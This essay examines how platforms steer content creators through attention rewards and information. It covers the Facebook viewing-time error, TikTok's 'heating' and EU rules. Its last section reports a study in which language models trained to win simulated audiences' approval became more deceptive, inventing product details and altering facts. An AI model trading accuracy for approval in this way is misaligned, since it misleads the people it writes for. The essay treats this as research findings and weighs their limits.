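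The need to prove oneself to an audience can also lower quality. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, consider a reader who doesn't know whether a news site is good. A good site sometimes has a solid story, sometimes only a risky one that may turn out to be false, and sometimes nothing. A bad site never has a real story. A story that proves true shows that the site is good and secures future visits, so a good site publishes risky stories as well as solid ones. A bad site may publish baseless stories to look like a good one. If risky stories are bad enough for the reader, he never visits, even when he is almost certain that the site is good. Deb and colleagues discuss subscriptions as an alternative to advertising in such markets.

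## Paying creators in attention

The threat of suspension works because a suspended creator loses her whole audience at once. A platform can also steer creators less drastically, by giving more exposure to the content it wants and less to the rest. It then only has to tell them how much attention their work will get, and doesn't have to tell them anything about demand.

Platforms can reward creators with attention because creators can sell it to sponsors. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, the economists Chen, Li and Preuss cite a forecast that American creators will get 59 percent of their social media revenue from sponsored content in 2026 and 24 percent from platform payments.

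### Making the schedule incentive compatible

In their model, a creator of ability θ who puts in effort e produces content of quality θe. Receiving X views is worth u(X) to her, so her payoff is u(X) − e. The platform can measure quality, for instance by testing a video on a few viewers, but it can't tell whether a good video came from talent or from hard work. It commits to an amount of attention X(θ) and a level of effort e(θ) for each ability. A creator takes part only if she does at least as well as by leaving:

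u(X(θ)) − e(θ) ≥ 0.

She must also have no reason to pass herself off as someone of ability θ′:

u(X(θ)) − e(θ) ≥ u(X(θ′)) − θ′e(θ′)/θ.

The last term is the effort she would need to match the quality the platform expects from the other type. In practice, the platform can publish how much attention each level of quality earns and let each creator pick the level that suits her, so she doesn't have to report her ability.

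Suppose 100 views are worth 10 to any creator and 400 views are worth 15. An ordinary creator has an ability of 1 and a skilled one has an ability of 2. If the platform offers 100 views for a quality of 10, the ordinary creator needs an effort of 10 and breaks even, while the skilled one needs an effort of 5 and gains 5. To get better work from the skilled creator, the platform can also offer 400 views for a quality of 20, which takes her an effort of 10 and again leaves her a gain of 5. If the platform asked for a higher quality, she would take the 100-view offer instead. If the platform knew her ability, it could demand a quality of 30 for the 400 views.

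### Why some viewers get content they don't want

An algorithm that shows viewers everything in their favourite category, whatever its quality, would give creators the same audience for bad work as for good. Creators would have no reason to make an effort, so quality would collapse and viewers would leave. This argument applies only to ranking by topic alone. Ranking by engagement, as in the models discussed earlier, rewards quality to some extent.

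A minimum standard restores some effort, but Chen and colleagues show that the platform can often do better by also recommending good work to people who don't care about its subject. Suppose 100 fans value each unit of quality at 1, another 300 viewers get nothing from this category, and watching any item takes time that a viewer values at 1. There are two ordinary creators and one skilled one. The table shows viewers' total gain after subtracting the value of their time.

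| Who sees the content | Quality, ordinary creators | Quality, skilled creator | Total gain to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans see all three creators | 10 | 10 | 2,700 |
| Fans see all three, others see only the skilled creator | 10 | 20 | 3,400 |
| Everyone sees all three | 15 | 15 | 3,300 |
| Everyone sees only the skilled creator | – | 30 | 2,600 |

In the second row, the 300 uninterested viewers lose 1 each, but the extra audience raises the skilled creator's quality by 10 for each of the 100 fans. Extending the same audience to the ordinary creators lowers the total. The skilled creator could then receive 400 views with a quality of 15, so the platform could no longer get a quality of 20 from her.

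Creators below a certain ability get no attention, while those just above it get a substantial amount. Chen and colleagues call this jump an attention cliff. It arises because creators given only a handful of viewers would put in too little effort to make content worth those viewers' time. The ability cutoff is higher in small categories, where fewer people benefit from better work. In one of their numerical examples, with abilities from 0 to 1, the cutoff was 0.13 in the largest category and 0.25 in the smallest, which had less than half as many viewers.

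The cliff also makes it important to announce the schedule. A creator just below the cutoff who improved slightly would still get no views, so she could not discover the reward by making small changes.

### Who bears the cost

Chen and colleagues compare the algorithm that earns the most from advertising with one that maximises viewers' total welfare and shows no adverts. If the platform knows exactly how much each viewer values quality, and watching is a small enough burden for viewers, the two algorithms recommend the same content but differ in who benefits. The advertising-funded platform adds adverts until each viewer is only just willing to stay, so every unwanted video takes the place of an advert. The platform loses revenue on these videos and recovers it from fans, who will put up with more adverts when the content improves. Without adverts, viewers keep the benefit, but the uninterested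 ones waste time on these videos.

A real platform can't tell exactly how keen each fan is. Suppose that showing a creator's work to 300 uninterested viewers would raise its quality by 3.5, and that half of her 100 fans value a unit of quality at 0.8 and half at 1.2. The fans would gain 350 in total and the uninterested viewers would lose 300, so the viewer-optimal algorithm would show them the work. The advertising-funded platform would not, because to keep the less keen fans it could add only enough adverts to take back 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 of each fan's gain. That is 280 in total, less than the 300 it would give up on the uninterested viewers.

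The viewer-optimal algorithm therefore shows people more content that isn't worth their time. Under some further conditions, including diminishing returns to exposure, every creator gets at least as much exposure from it as from the advertising-funded one, and average quality in each category is at least as high. But the gains are for viewers as a whole, not necessarily for every group. In another numerical example, which includes advertising, everything a small category's viewers gained from their own category was used up supporting creators in a larger one. These viewers saw no adverts because they had no patience left for them.

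Qian and Jain (2024), in *Digital Content Creation*, also find that imperfect matches can raise quality. In their model, the platform shares advertising revenue with creators, so creators' income depends on how many people it sends them. Biasing recommendations away from each user's ideal match can give creators a reason to improve their content, and may leave the platform, users and creators all better off.

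Users gain overall only if the improvement in quality outweighs the worse matches. Suppose the platform gives 20 of 100 users a match that is worse by 2 points, and creators respond by raising quality by 1 point for everyone. Users gain 100 − 40 = 60 points in total, though the 20 with worse matches still lose 1 point each. Creators gain only if their extra revenue outweighs their extra effort.

Qian and Jain find that the platform, creators and users can all benefit when the platform has more accurate information about users' preferences. But users may be worse off if they know more themselves and rely less on recommendations, probably because the platform then controls less of the demand and has less to reward creators with.

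### When cash is cheaper

Platforms such as YouTube and TikTok also pay creators money. Suppose another 1,000 views are worth $8 to a creator. Giving her those views is cheaper for the platform than paying her $8 if it could have earned $5 by using that time for adverts, but not if it could have earned $10. In Chen and colleagues' model, the platform pays only the most able creators in cash, if each extra view is worth less to a creator than the one before. Creators who reach only viewers interested in their own category get no money, because that attention also benefits the viewers.

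As advertising becomes more profitable, the platform shifts from rewarding creators with mismatched exposure to paying them cash, and recommendations become more relevant. Restrictions on targeted advertising could have the opposite effect. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it covers only one of the ways such restrictions affect users.

### Reward rules for competing creators

Creators in the main version of this model don't take viewers from one another, because watching one more item always takes a viewer the same effort. When Chen and colleagues made attention scarcer in a numerical example, increasing the number of creators by half reduced the share who got any exposure from 50 to 37.5 percent. When creators compete for viewers, a reward rule also has to account for how each creator's choice affects her rivals.

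Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, look for a recommendation rule that is both fair and stable. Fairness includes treating equally satisfying items equally and giving a user's favourite the best chance of being shown. Stability means there is always an equilibrium in which creators don't randomise. They prove that no rule that always shows every user something can guarantee both.

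The proof uses a game like rock, paper, scissors. Two creators choose among three items, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third. If the platform always shows each user the better match, whoever has the losing item will switch, and the switching never ends.

Their solution, the Shapley mediator, sometimes shows nothing. The platform considers every order in which the creators could join and credits each creator with the amount by which her item raises the user's best available satisfaction when she joins. It shows her item with a probability equal to her average credit over all the orders. Suppose two items would give a user satisfaction of 0.9 and 0.8. The better item earns a credit of 0.9 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so the platform shows it with probability 0.5. The other earns 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its probability is 0.4.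 The platform shows neither item with probability 0.1.

This changes what creators make. In one of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's examples, the first creator has two options and the second has only one:

| Item | User 1's satisfaction | User 2's satisfaction | User 3's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First creator, option A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First creator, option B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second creator | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

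If the platform shows each user the best item, option A is shown to two users and option B to only one, so the first creator chooses A, although user 3 gets a poor match. Under the Shapley mediator, she gets 0.70 views on average from A and 1.60 from B, so she chooses B. If seeing nothing is worth zero, users' total expected satisfaction rises from 2.0 to about 2.15, even though the platform sometimes leaves the slot empty. It would be 2.6 if she chose B and the platform always filled the slot, but she would then go back to A.

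An empty recommendation slot may matter little in a navigation app, one of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's examples, because the user still sees the map. It matters more on a video platform, where people come for the recommendations.

*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, by Yao and colleagues, avoids this problem by separating creators' rewards from what users see. It calls the usual reward rules merit-based and monotone. Under a merit-based rule, more relevant content gets at least as much reward as less relevant content, and a creator never gains when a rival's content becomes more relevant. Under a monotone rule, creators' total reward never falls when one creator's content becomes more relevant. Rewarding views meets both conditions, and so does rewarding engagement in typical cases.

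Suppose four users want comedy, one wants gardening and one wants chess. Each of three creators can serve any one of these groups perfectly, and each user looks at only one item. If the platform rewards creators by the view, three comedy creators get 4/3 views each on average. A creator who moved to gardening or chess would get only one, so all three stay in comedy and the gardening and chess users get nothing. Yao and colleagues prove that every merit-based monotone rule leads to this outcome in markets of this form. As such markets grow, the creators provide at most K/(K + 1) of the best possible welfare, where K is the number of recommendations each user looks at, so they provide at most half when K is 1.

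Their alternative, a backward rewarding mechanism, bases a creator's pay for each user on her own relevance and that of the creators ranked below her. In its simplest form, the creator in position i receives

r(i) · (σ(i) − σ(i+1)) + r(i+1) · (σ(i+1) − σ(i+2)) + …,

where σ(i) is the relevance of the item in position i and r(i) is how much attention users give that position. The sum continues to the last creator, after whom relevance counts as zero. It equals what the user would lose if this creator's item disappeared.

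In the comedy example, only the first position counts, so a creator earns only her item's lead over the next best one. Three equally good comedy creators have no lead and earn nothing. If one moves to gardening and another to chess, those two earn 1 each and the third earns 4 from comedy. If users gave the second item half as much attention as the first, two comedy creators would earn 2 each, and it would be right for both to stay, because a second comedy item would be worth more to users than a first item on chess.

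With these weights, a change that raises a creator's own payoff raises total welfare by the same amount. The best overall arrangement is therefore always an equilibrium, though creators may get stuck in a worse one. In simulations with ten creators, backward rewards did better than paying by views or engagement, mainly by serving smaller groups. The advantage shrank when creators found it harder to leave their usual content. The Shapley mediator is the special case with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

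Creators might still dislike the rule. A comedian who earns 4 would earn nothing if an equally good rival arrived, even though her own work hadn't changed. The rule also depends on precise estimates of the difference between one item and the next, and Yao and colleagues leave estimation errors and budget limits to future work.

### Attracting good newcomers

Newcomers have no record for these rules to reward. Nguyen's 2025 paper, *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, proposes guaranteeing every new creator some early views, then promoting those who get enough positive reactions and giving them a one-time bounty. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that creators can't manipulate the early reactions.

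Suppose a newcomer gets ten guaranteed views and needs at least three positive reactions to pass a test. If she improves her work so that 30 percent of viewers respond well instead of 20 percent, her chance of passing rises from 32 to 62 percent. An improvement from 60 to 70 percent raises it only from 98.8 to 99.8 percent. The test therefore motivates creators near the bar to improve but gives those well above it little reason to.

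The bounty makes up for the creator's receiving only a share α of the value she generates. If P is her chance of passing, P′ is how fast P rises with quality μ, q is the number of guaranteed views and H is the number that follow a pass, the right bounty is

B = (1 − α) · (q + HP + μHP′) / P′,

where μ is the quality that would be best for the platform and creator together. With α = 0.5, H = 20 and the test above, the bounty is worth about 7 positive reactions if the best μ is 0.3. If the best μ is 0.6, it is worth about 76, and almost every creator at that level collects it. The platform would do better to raise the bar.

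Nguyen also shows that the platform should give the guaranteed views as early as possible, because creators value early views more than later ones and the platform learns as much from ten reactions whenever they arrive. Like Google's temporary audience promises, the guarantee reduces the risk of making something new. But in the model, every positive reaction counts as valuable, so in practice the bounty could also reward clickbait.

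### Are users misled?

A platform can tell creators everything about an attention schedule and still mislead viewers. In Chen and colleagues' model, the feed as a whole must be at least as good for a viewer as leaving, but each item need not be. Suppose a viewer gets a net gain of 2 from each of eight items and a net loss of 1 from each of two others that the platform included to reward their creators. He gains 14 overall, so he stays, but he would gain 16 if he could skip those two.

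The model assumes that the viewer can't skip the two unwanted items, because viewers can't judge content before watching it. The platform also mixes unwanted items and adverts in with the rest, so he can't stop before reaching them. If the platform labelled the two items "not for you", he would skip them and their creators would lose the reward. Recommending each item separately would therefore fail the obedience condition, and the scheme works only because viewers have to accept the feed as a bundle.

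Recommending a subsidised item is deceptive and damaging by Sobel's definition if the viewer takes it as a sign that they will like it. A viewer who knows how the platform builds the feed would not be deceived by the standard of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, even if they couldn't tell which items were subsidised. A platform could meet that standard by stating that some recommendations are there to support creators, and roughly how many. Labelling a subsidised item "because you like cookery" would give a false reason. Users who object also need a way to opt out. Chen and colleagues note that Instagram has offered chronological feeds of followed and favourite accounts since 2022.

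### Attention or information?

The documentary example allows a direct comparison of the two methods. In this example, demand is high with probability 0.3, and the creator gains or loses 1.

| Method | Film made | Average cost of extra exposure | Creator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recommendation, no extra exposure | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| No information, extra exposure worth 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
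| Demand published, extra exposure worth 1 when it is low | 100% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Exposure is measured here by its value to the creator. The platform and its users may lose more or less than that, depending on whether those who see the film enjoy it. Like the subsidy in the two-creator example, exposure can steer even a creator who knows all the facts, but the platform needs to give her less of it when she doesn't know them. A platform that rewards creators with attention therefore still has a reason to withhold information.

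The two methods also require different knowledge. To use information, the platform has to know more about demand than the creator does, and enough about her beliefs and costs to predict her response. To use attention, it can measure the quality of the finished work. It doesn't need to know each creator's ability, but it needs to know how abilities vary, how much creators value views and what viewers want. In an earlier version of their paper, from June 2026, Chen and colleagues point out that this can conflict with privacy, because a platform becomes less willing to support niche categories when it knows less about its viewers.

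Information is the better tool when a creator would serve an audience if she knew it existed. But information can't make her work harder if the platform will give her the same audience anyway. The platform can get her to work harder by rewarding effort with attention. She can compare the views she receives with the schedule the platform published, though she still relies on the platform to count them honestly.

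## False metrics and hidden boosts at Facebook and TikTok

Creators who work for attention have to trust the platform's measure of it, because only the platform can see who watched. Facebook published a wrong figure for viewing time for about 18 months or longer. The reported problem at TikTok was that staff secretly picked some of the videos that got the views.

### How Facebook overstated viewing time

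In May 2014, Facebook began reporting an "average duration of video viewed". It defined this as the total time people spent watching a video, divided by the number of people who had played it. In practice, it included time from views shorter than three seconds in the total, but divided by only the number of views that lasted three seconds or more.

Advertisers led by the marketing agency LLE One sued Facebook over the figure. LLE One's *Fourth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2018) illustrates the error with four people who watch a video for 1, 2, 4 and 9 seconds. Their total is 16 seconds, so the true average is 4 seconds, but Facebook's method divides 16 by 2 and gives 8. Bailey (2016), in *Facebook apologizes to advertisers for counting error*, reported that Facebook had left out the short views altogether, which would have given 6.5. The complaint's version matches the explanation that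 David Fischer, a Facebook vice president, published in September 2016.

The size of the error depends on how many people scrolled straight past:

reported average / true average = all plays / plays of three seconds or more.

This makes it possible to work out what each side's figures imply about viewers.

| Figure | Overstatement | Plays that lasted three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, to some advertisers | 60–80% | 56–63% |
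| Plaintiffs' range | 150–900% | 10–40% |
| Internal example: 2.0 seconds reported as 17.5 | 775% | 11% |
| Internal example: 2.4 seconds reported as 17.3 | 621% | 14% |

According to Facebook, more than half of plays lasted at least three seconds. In the two examples, which the plaintiffs say Facebook treated internally as typical, only about one in eight did.

It is also unclear when the error began. The complaint dates it to May 2014, but LLE One's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval and to Direct Notice of Settlement* (2019), filed after the plaintiffs inspected Facebook's source code, dates it to February 2015.

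### What Facebook knew, and when

Facebook admitted the error in September 2016. It said it had discovered the problem about a month earlier and fixed it immediately. The plaintiffs allege that its engineers had known for more than a year.

According to the complaint, several advertisers asked in 2015 about implausible figures, such as ones implying that every viewer had watched a video to the end. In July 2015, a Facebook engineer described the mismatch in an internal message. In June 2016, an engineering manager wrote that there had been "no progress on the task for a year". The plaintiffs quote an internal plan to "obfuscate the fact that we screwed up the math" and say that Facebook kept publishing the wrong figures for several more months while it prepared to replace them quietly under a new name.

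The complaint also describes an earlier error, with a different cause, that inflated the same figures by 40 percent. Facebook allegedly found the error in January 2015 and corrected it gradually so that advertisers wouldn't notice a sudden drop.

Facebook maintained that the later error was an innocent mistake and argued that it had not affected what the company charged. TheWrap's *Facebook Inflated Video Views up to 900 Percent, Amended Lawsuit Says* reports that Facebook also denied failing to notify its partners. The court refused to dismiss the fraud claim, but Facebook settled for $40 million before the plaintiffs had to prove it. The company still called the case "without merit", according to Fortune (2019).

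In its *Order and Judgment Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed whether Facebook had fixed the error promptly as a question the advertisers had in common, but did not answer it. After legal fees and costs, the settlement left about $27 million for more than a million advertisers, or less than $28 each on average.

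The error is therefore certain, but the concealment is an allegation supported by quotations from internal messages, and nobody has proved intent. Even an innocent error was misreporting, because Facebook had published a definition of the figure, which made the figure false in a way that a noisy "make it" under an announced rule is not. Whether Facebook was also dishonest depends on what it knew.

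### Did the figure push publishers into video?

The false figure reached publishers as well as advertisers. Fortune (2016) reported that media companies relied on it to show their videos' value. According to Business Insider's *Publishers are fired up at Facebook and blaming the company for layoffs*, at least seven major publishers, including Mic and Bleacher Report, said between February and July 2016 that they would make more video and cut back on text. The error was still in place during those months. Nieman Lab (2019), a site that covers journalism, argued that publishers trusted Facebook's data over their own and believed it showed a huge audience for news video. Meanwhile, Facebook executives were promoting video at industry events.

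But publishers had other reasons to make videos. In June 2014, Facebook announced that it would show more videos to people who seemed to like them, which Nieman Lab treats as the start of the "pivot to video". Griffith (2015) reported that creators with more than a million followers reached 35 percent of their audience on average with videos, 14 percent with photos and 4 percent with text. A publisher who knew the true viewing times could still have switched to video for the extra reach. The Columbia Journalism Review also attributes the pivot to publishers' dependence on Facebook for traffic. Pixel Envy's *Lawsuit Alleges Facebook Inflated Video Ad Viewing Times for Over a Year* notes that Facebook was also paying some publishers to make videos.

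The timing is also ambiguous, because Mic dismissed 25 editorial staff in 2017, after Facebook had corrected the figure. Mic may have been following a plan based on the old numbers, or it may have wanted video for other reasons. Laura Hazard Owen, who examined the question for Nieman Lab in 2018, wrote that it was impossible to say whether media executives truly believed in news video.

Facebook was using exposure, payment and information to encourage the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much the false information contributed. Records showing that a publisher used the average viewing time to justify a particular decision would be much stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing. The journalists who lost their jobs were not part of the settlement.

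### Heating at TikTok

In January 2023, Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could make chosen videos go viral, a practice they called "heating". An employee would select a video, and the system would put it into users' feeds until it reached a set number of views. She based the report on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. According to one document, heated videos accounted for about 1 to 2 percent of all daily views.

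Employees used heating partly to attract influencers and brands by giving their videos large audiences. Some also broke the rules by heating their own accounts or those of people close to them. Heated videos carried no label, so neither viewers nor creators could tell them apart from videos the algorithm had chosen.

TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said that only a few people in the United States could approve such promotion there, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002 percent of videos in users' main feeds. This figure and the one in the internal document could both be correct, because TikTok's is a share of videos and the document's is a share of views. If both applied to the same market, the average promoted video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video.

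As with the Twitter boost described earlier, the views came from real people, but a creator could easily misread them. Suppose TikTok wants to attract 1,000 brands, each of which posts one video. Twenty videos become hits on their own, and staff turn 60 of the others into hits by heating them. If a brand has a hit and has never heard of heating, it concludes that TikTok users like its work. A brand that knows these numbers sees a 20 in 80 chance, or one in four, that its hit happened without heating. The first brand might sign a contract or hire a video team because of an audience that disappears when the heating stops.

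Heating could also mislead creators whose own videos were never heated. If they copied heated videos, they would be following the choices of TikTok's staff, which might have little to do with what viewers wanted.

In July 2024, the US Justice Department cited heating in court filings defending a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. It argued that the company could use the practice to covertly manipulate what Americans saw. The argument concerned foreign influence on viewers, and individual creators did not learn from it whether staff had heated their videos.

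### Could published totals keep a platform honest?

A platform could break its announced rule for choosing messages without any single creator noticing. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study receivers who can't see how a sender chooses its messages but can see how often it sends each one. For example, an employer may know what share of a university's students get an A without knowing which of them deserved it. They call a rule credible if the sender can't gain by switching to another rule that sends each message as often as the original did.

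Suppose the documentary platform advises 100 creators, each considering a different film. Demand is high for 30 of the films. The platform's best rule is to say "make it" for those 30 and for 30 of the other 70. If it has to publish the totals, it can't say "make it" to everyone. But it could secretly say "don't make it" for all 30 high-demand films and "make it" for 60 low-demand ones, and the totals would still be 60 and 40. Whether it would gain from this swap depends on what it wants:

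| What the platform earns | If it follows the rule | If it swaps | Is the rule credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every film made | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 2 for each high-demand film made, 1 for each low-demand one | 90 | 60 | Yes |
| 2 for every film made, 1 for each high-demand film left unmade | 120 | 150 | No |

The second platform has the same payoffs as a school in Lin and Liu's paper that would rather place good students than weak ones. The third has the same payoffs as a used-car dealer who wants to sell every car but loses less by keeping a good one than a bad one. A platform with its own studio could be in the dealer's position if it could make the neglected high-demand films itself.

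Lin and Liu's general test has two parts. The scheme must satisfy the obedience condition, and the sender must not gain from any exchange of recommendations between states. In the documentary example, where u is the platform's payoff, the second part is

u(high, make) + u(low, don't) ≥ u(high, don't) + u(low, make).

For the third platform, the left side is 2 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 2, so the test fails. No other informative rule would work for this platform, because any message that persuaded creators to make films would have to be sent more often for high-demand films, and the platform could always gain by swapping some of those messages to low-demand films. With more states or actions, the test also has to rule out longer chains of exchanges.

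If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, as with the first platform, every scheme that satisfies obedience is credible. Many models of persuasion assume such a sender, and in those models publishing the totals could replace full commitment. But the first platform neither gains nor loses by swapping, so even a slight preference for the low-demand films would make it break its rule.

Creators treat a hit as a sign of what viewers want, and a platform could exploit this through heating, in which staff turn a chosen video into a hit. Because users have limited time, the heated video takes views from others, and the total number of hits may barely change. A creator who saw only the totals could not tell that staff had replaced one hit with another. TikTok had a reason to do this because it cared which brands and influencers got the hits.

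Facebook's error was different because it raised the reported average viewing time of any video that some people had scrolled past. Published totals might have exposed the error, but only to someone who knew roughly what those totals should have been. Platforms don't routinely provide the data for such comparisons. *Rich-Get-Richer* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026) notes that platforms don't disclose creators' earnings or how they optimise their algorithms.

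### Checking individual claims

Creators might instead check what a platform tells them. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, model a platform that can recommend a safe product or a risky one that earns the platform more. Consumers can check whether the risky product is good before accepting it, though checking is harder for some than for others. The model is about consumers, but a creator deciding whether to believe a demand figure has a similar choice.

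Suppose the platform earns 4 when someone accepts the risky product and 1 when someone accepts the safe one. If it can't commit to a recommendation policy in advance, it keeps adding false recommendations, and more consumers respond by checking. It stops when only a quarter of consumers accept without checking, because a false recommendation then earns 4 × 1/4 = 1, no more than an honest one. If checking becomes easier, the platform reaches this point sooner and makes fewer false recommendations.

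When products are very difficult to check, the platform recommends every risky one, because more than a quarter of consumers may still accept its recommendations blindly. Creators who rely on a platform's own viewing figures are in a similar position if no outsider can measure them. After Facebook admitted its error, several advertising companies called for independent verification. "The referee and player cannot be the same person," said Martin Sorrell, then head of the advertising group WPP, as quoted in the complaint.

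Easier checking can hurt consumers if the platform can commit to a recommendation policy. In one of Gao and Ma's examples, half of the risky products are bad. Checking is easy for 70 percent of consumers and takes the others 20 times as much effort on average. As checking gets easier for everyone, the share of risky products that are both bad and recommended jumps at one point from 19 to 46 percent, and consumer welfare falls by 6 percent. The platform had been limiting false recommendations so that the first group would trust it without checking. Once most of that group would check anyway, the platform does better by exploiting the others.

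Better analytics tools might similarly protect professional creators while giving a platform less reason to be honest with amateurs. But Gao and Ma prove that, for any given cost of checking, a committed platform makes no more false recommendations than an uncommitted one, and consumers are at least as well off.

### Reputation when most lies go unnoticed

A platform that can't commit might still be honest to protect its reputation. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, examine how well this works when a public score records only the lies that someone detects. Their example is a seller of refurbished phones. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is bad and falls when someone catches a lie. If the seller lies about a share u of its bad phones, and each lie has a probability d of detection, the score settles at

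(1 − u) / (1 − u + d·u).

In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, if 30 percent of phones are good and d is 0.3, the seller does best by lying about half of its bad phones. Its score is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15) = 0.77, although it is honest about bad phones only half the time. Buyers who take the score at face value believe that 65 percent of the phones the seller describes as good are good, but only 46 percent are. The seller sells 42 percent of its phones, compared with 30 percent if it were always honest.

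This advantage disappears if buyers know the detection rate and correct for it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin also find that, when the score changes slowly, the seller gains nothing from alternately building trust and exploiting it unless demand is seasonal.

Creators face the same lack of evidence. Facebook announced 12 measurement errors between September 2016 and November 2017, according to the advertisers' complaint, but these were only the errors that came to light. Creators learned about heating because employees spoke to a journalist. In Google's prompting model, a creator can at least see whether a promised audience arrived, but if a platform overstates average viewing time or hides a boost, she may never find evidence of it. A platform's clean record is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless she knows how likely outsiders were to discover a problem.

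### What European law requires

Laws can make an announced rule more believable by requiring platforms to publish it and punishing them for breaking it. Article 5 of the European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, requires online marketplaces and similar services to publish the main parameters that determine ranking and explain their relative importance. If businesses can pay to influence their ranking, the service has to disclose that too. It doesn't have to reveal its algorithm or details that would help people manipulate results. This exception fits the theoretical case for partial disclosure.

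The regulation protects businesses that use a platform to offer goods or services to consumers, so it covers a creator who sells courses more clearly than one who lives on advertising revenue. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus package, arguing that newer laws largely cover the same ground. The proposal would remove Article 5, which stays in force unless the repeal takes effect.

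Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, one of the newer laws, requires online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This applies whether or not a creator sells anything. The Act defines a recommender system as fully or partly automated, so the definition could cover a feed in which staff override an algorithm. But a platform might argue that an intervention affecting 0.002 percent of videos is not a main parameter. Even if the platform disclosed that staff promote some videos, a creator would not know from that whether they had promoted hers.

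Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms must give that user specific reasons. The duty covers demotion as well as removal. The platform has to state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can appeal.

The Amsterdam District Court applied this article in *Mekić v X* in July 2024. In October 2023, X had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find in searches without telling him. X later explained that its automated systems had wrongly flagged a post about EU plans to combat child sexual abuse material. The court ruled that X had breached Article 17 by failing to give him proper reasons, and had also breached its contract with him as a paying subscriber. Mekić had to notice the restriction himself before he could challenge it, so the ruling does little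 to help creators who never suspect one.

The largest platforms must also pay for yearly independent audits of whether they comply with the Act. An auditor with access to internal systems could detect a swap that published totals would not reveal, so the audits bring an announced ranking rule closer to commitment. But none of these three articles requires a platform's viewing figures to be accurate. The advertisers who sued Facebook relied on California law and on having bought a service.

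Article 17 also covers only restrictions. If staff promote a rival's video and a creator loses views as a result, the platform owes her no explanation, because it has not restricted her content under its terms. The rival gets no notice either, and may take the extra views as a sign of audience demand.

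## Language models as content producers and as buyers

A human creator can ask why a post did well. Training a language model on audience reactions makes well-received output more likely regardless of why it succeeded, so the training can reinforce a false claim as easily as a true one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models trained to win over an audience become less honest.

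### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose which they would buy, vote for or like. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20 people, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

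The researchers compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does this and also trains the model to predict each audience member's comments on the two versions, which may help it learn which parts of a message worked.

They then compared the trained models with the originals on new material and used GPT-4o to check the output for problems. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 7.5 points means the simulated audience chose the trained model's version 57.5 percent of the time.

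| Task and model | Gain over the original model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
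| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama. In one social media post, the trained model changed a reported death toll of "at least 78" to 80. In one sales pitch, it described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material.

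El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Their summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent.

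### Did the false claims win votes and likes?

These results show that training on approval can make a model less accurate, but they don't show that the false claims caused the approval. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive, but its sales barely improved, and Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. A more direct test would check whether the audience chose false versions more often than accurate ones.

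The simulated audience saw the posts but not the articles behind them, so it had little chance of noticing that a death toll was wrong. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, income and education, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

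Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to people. In a survey, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent. El and Zou treat these choices as independent, although 38 people made all of them, so the result is less certain than they report. The survey covered only sales and did not test whether deceptive descriptions did better than honest ones.

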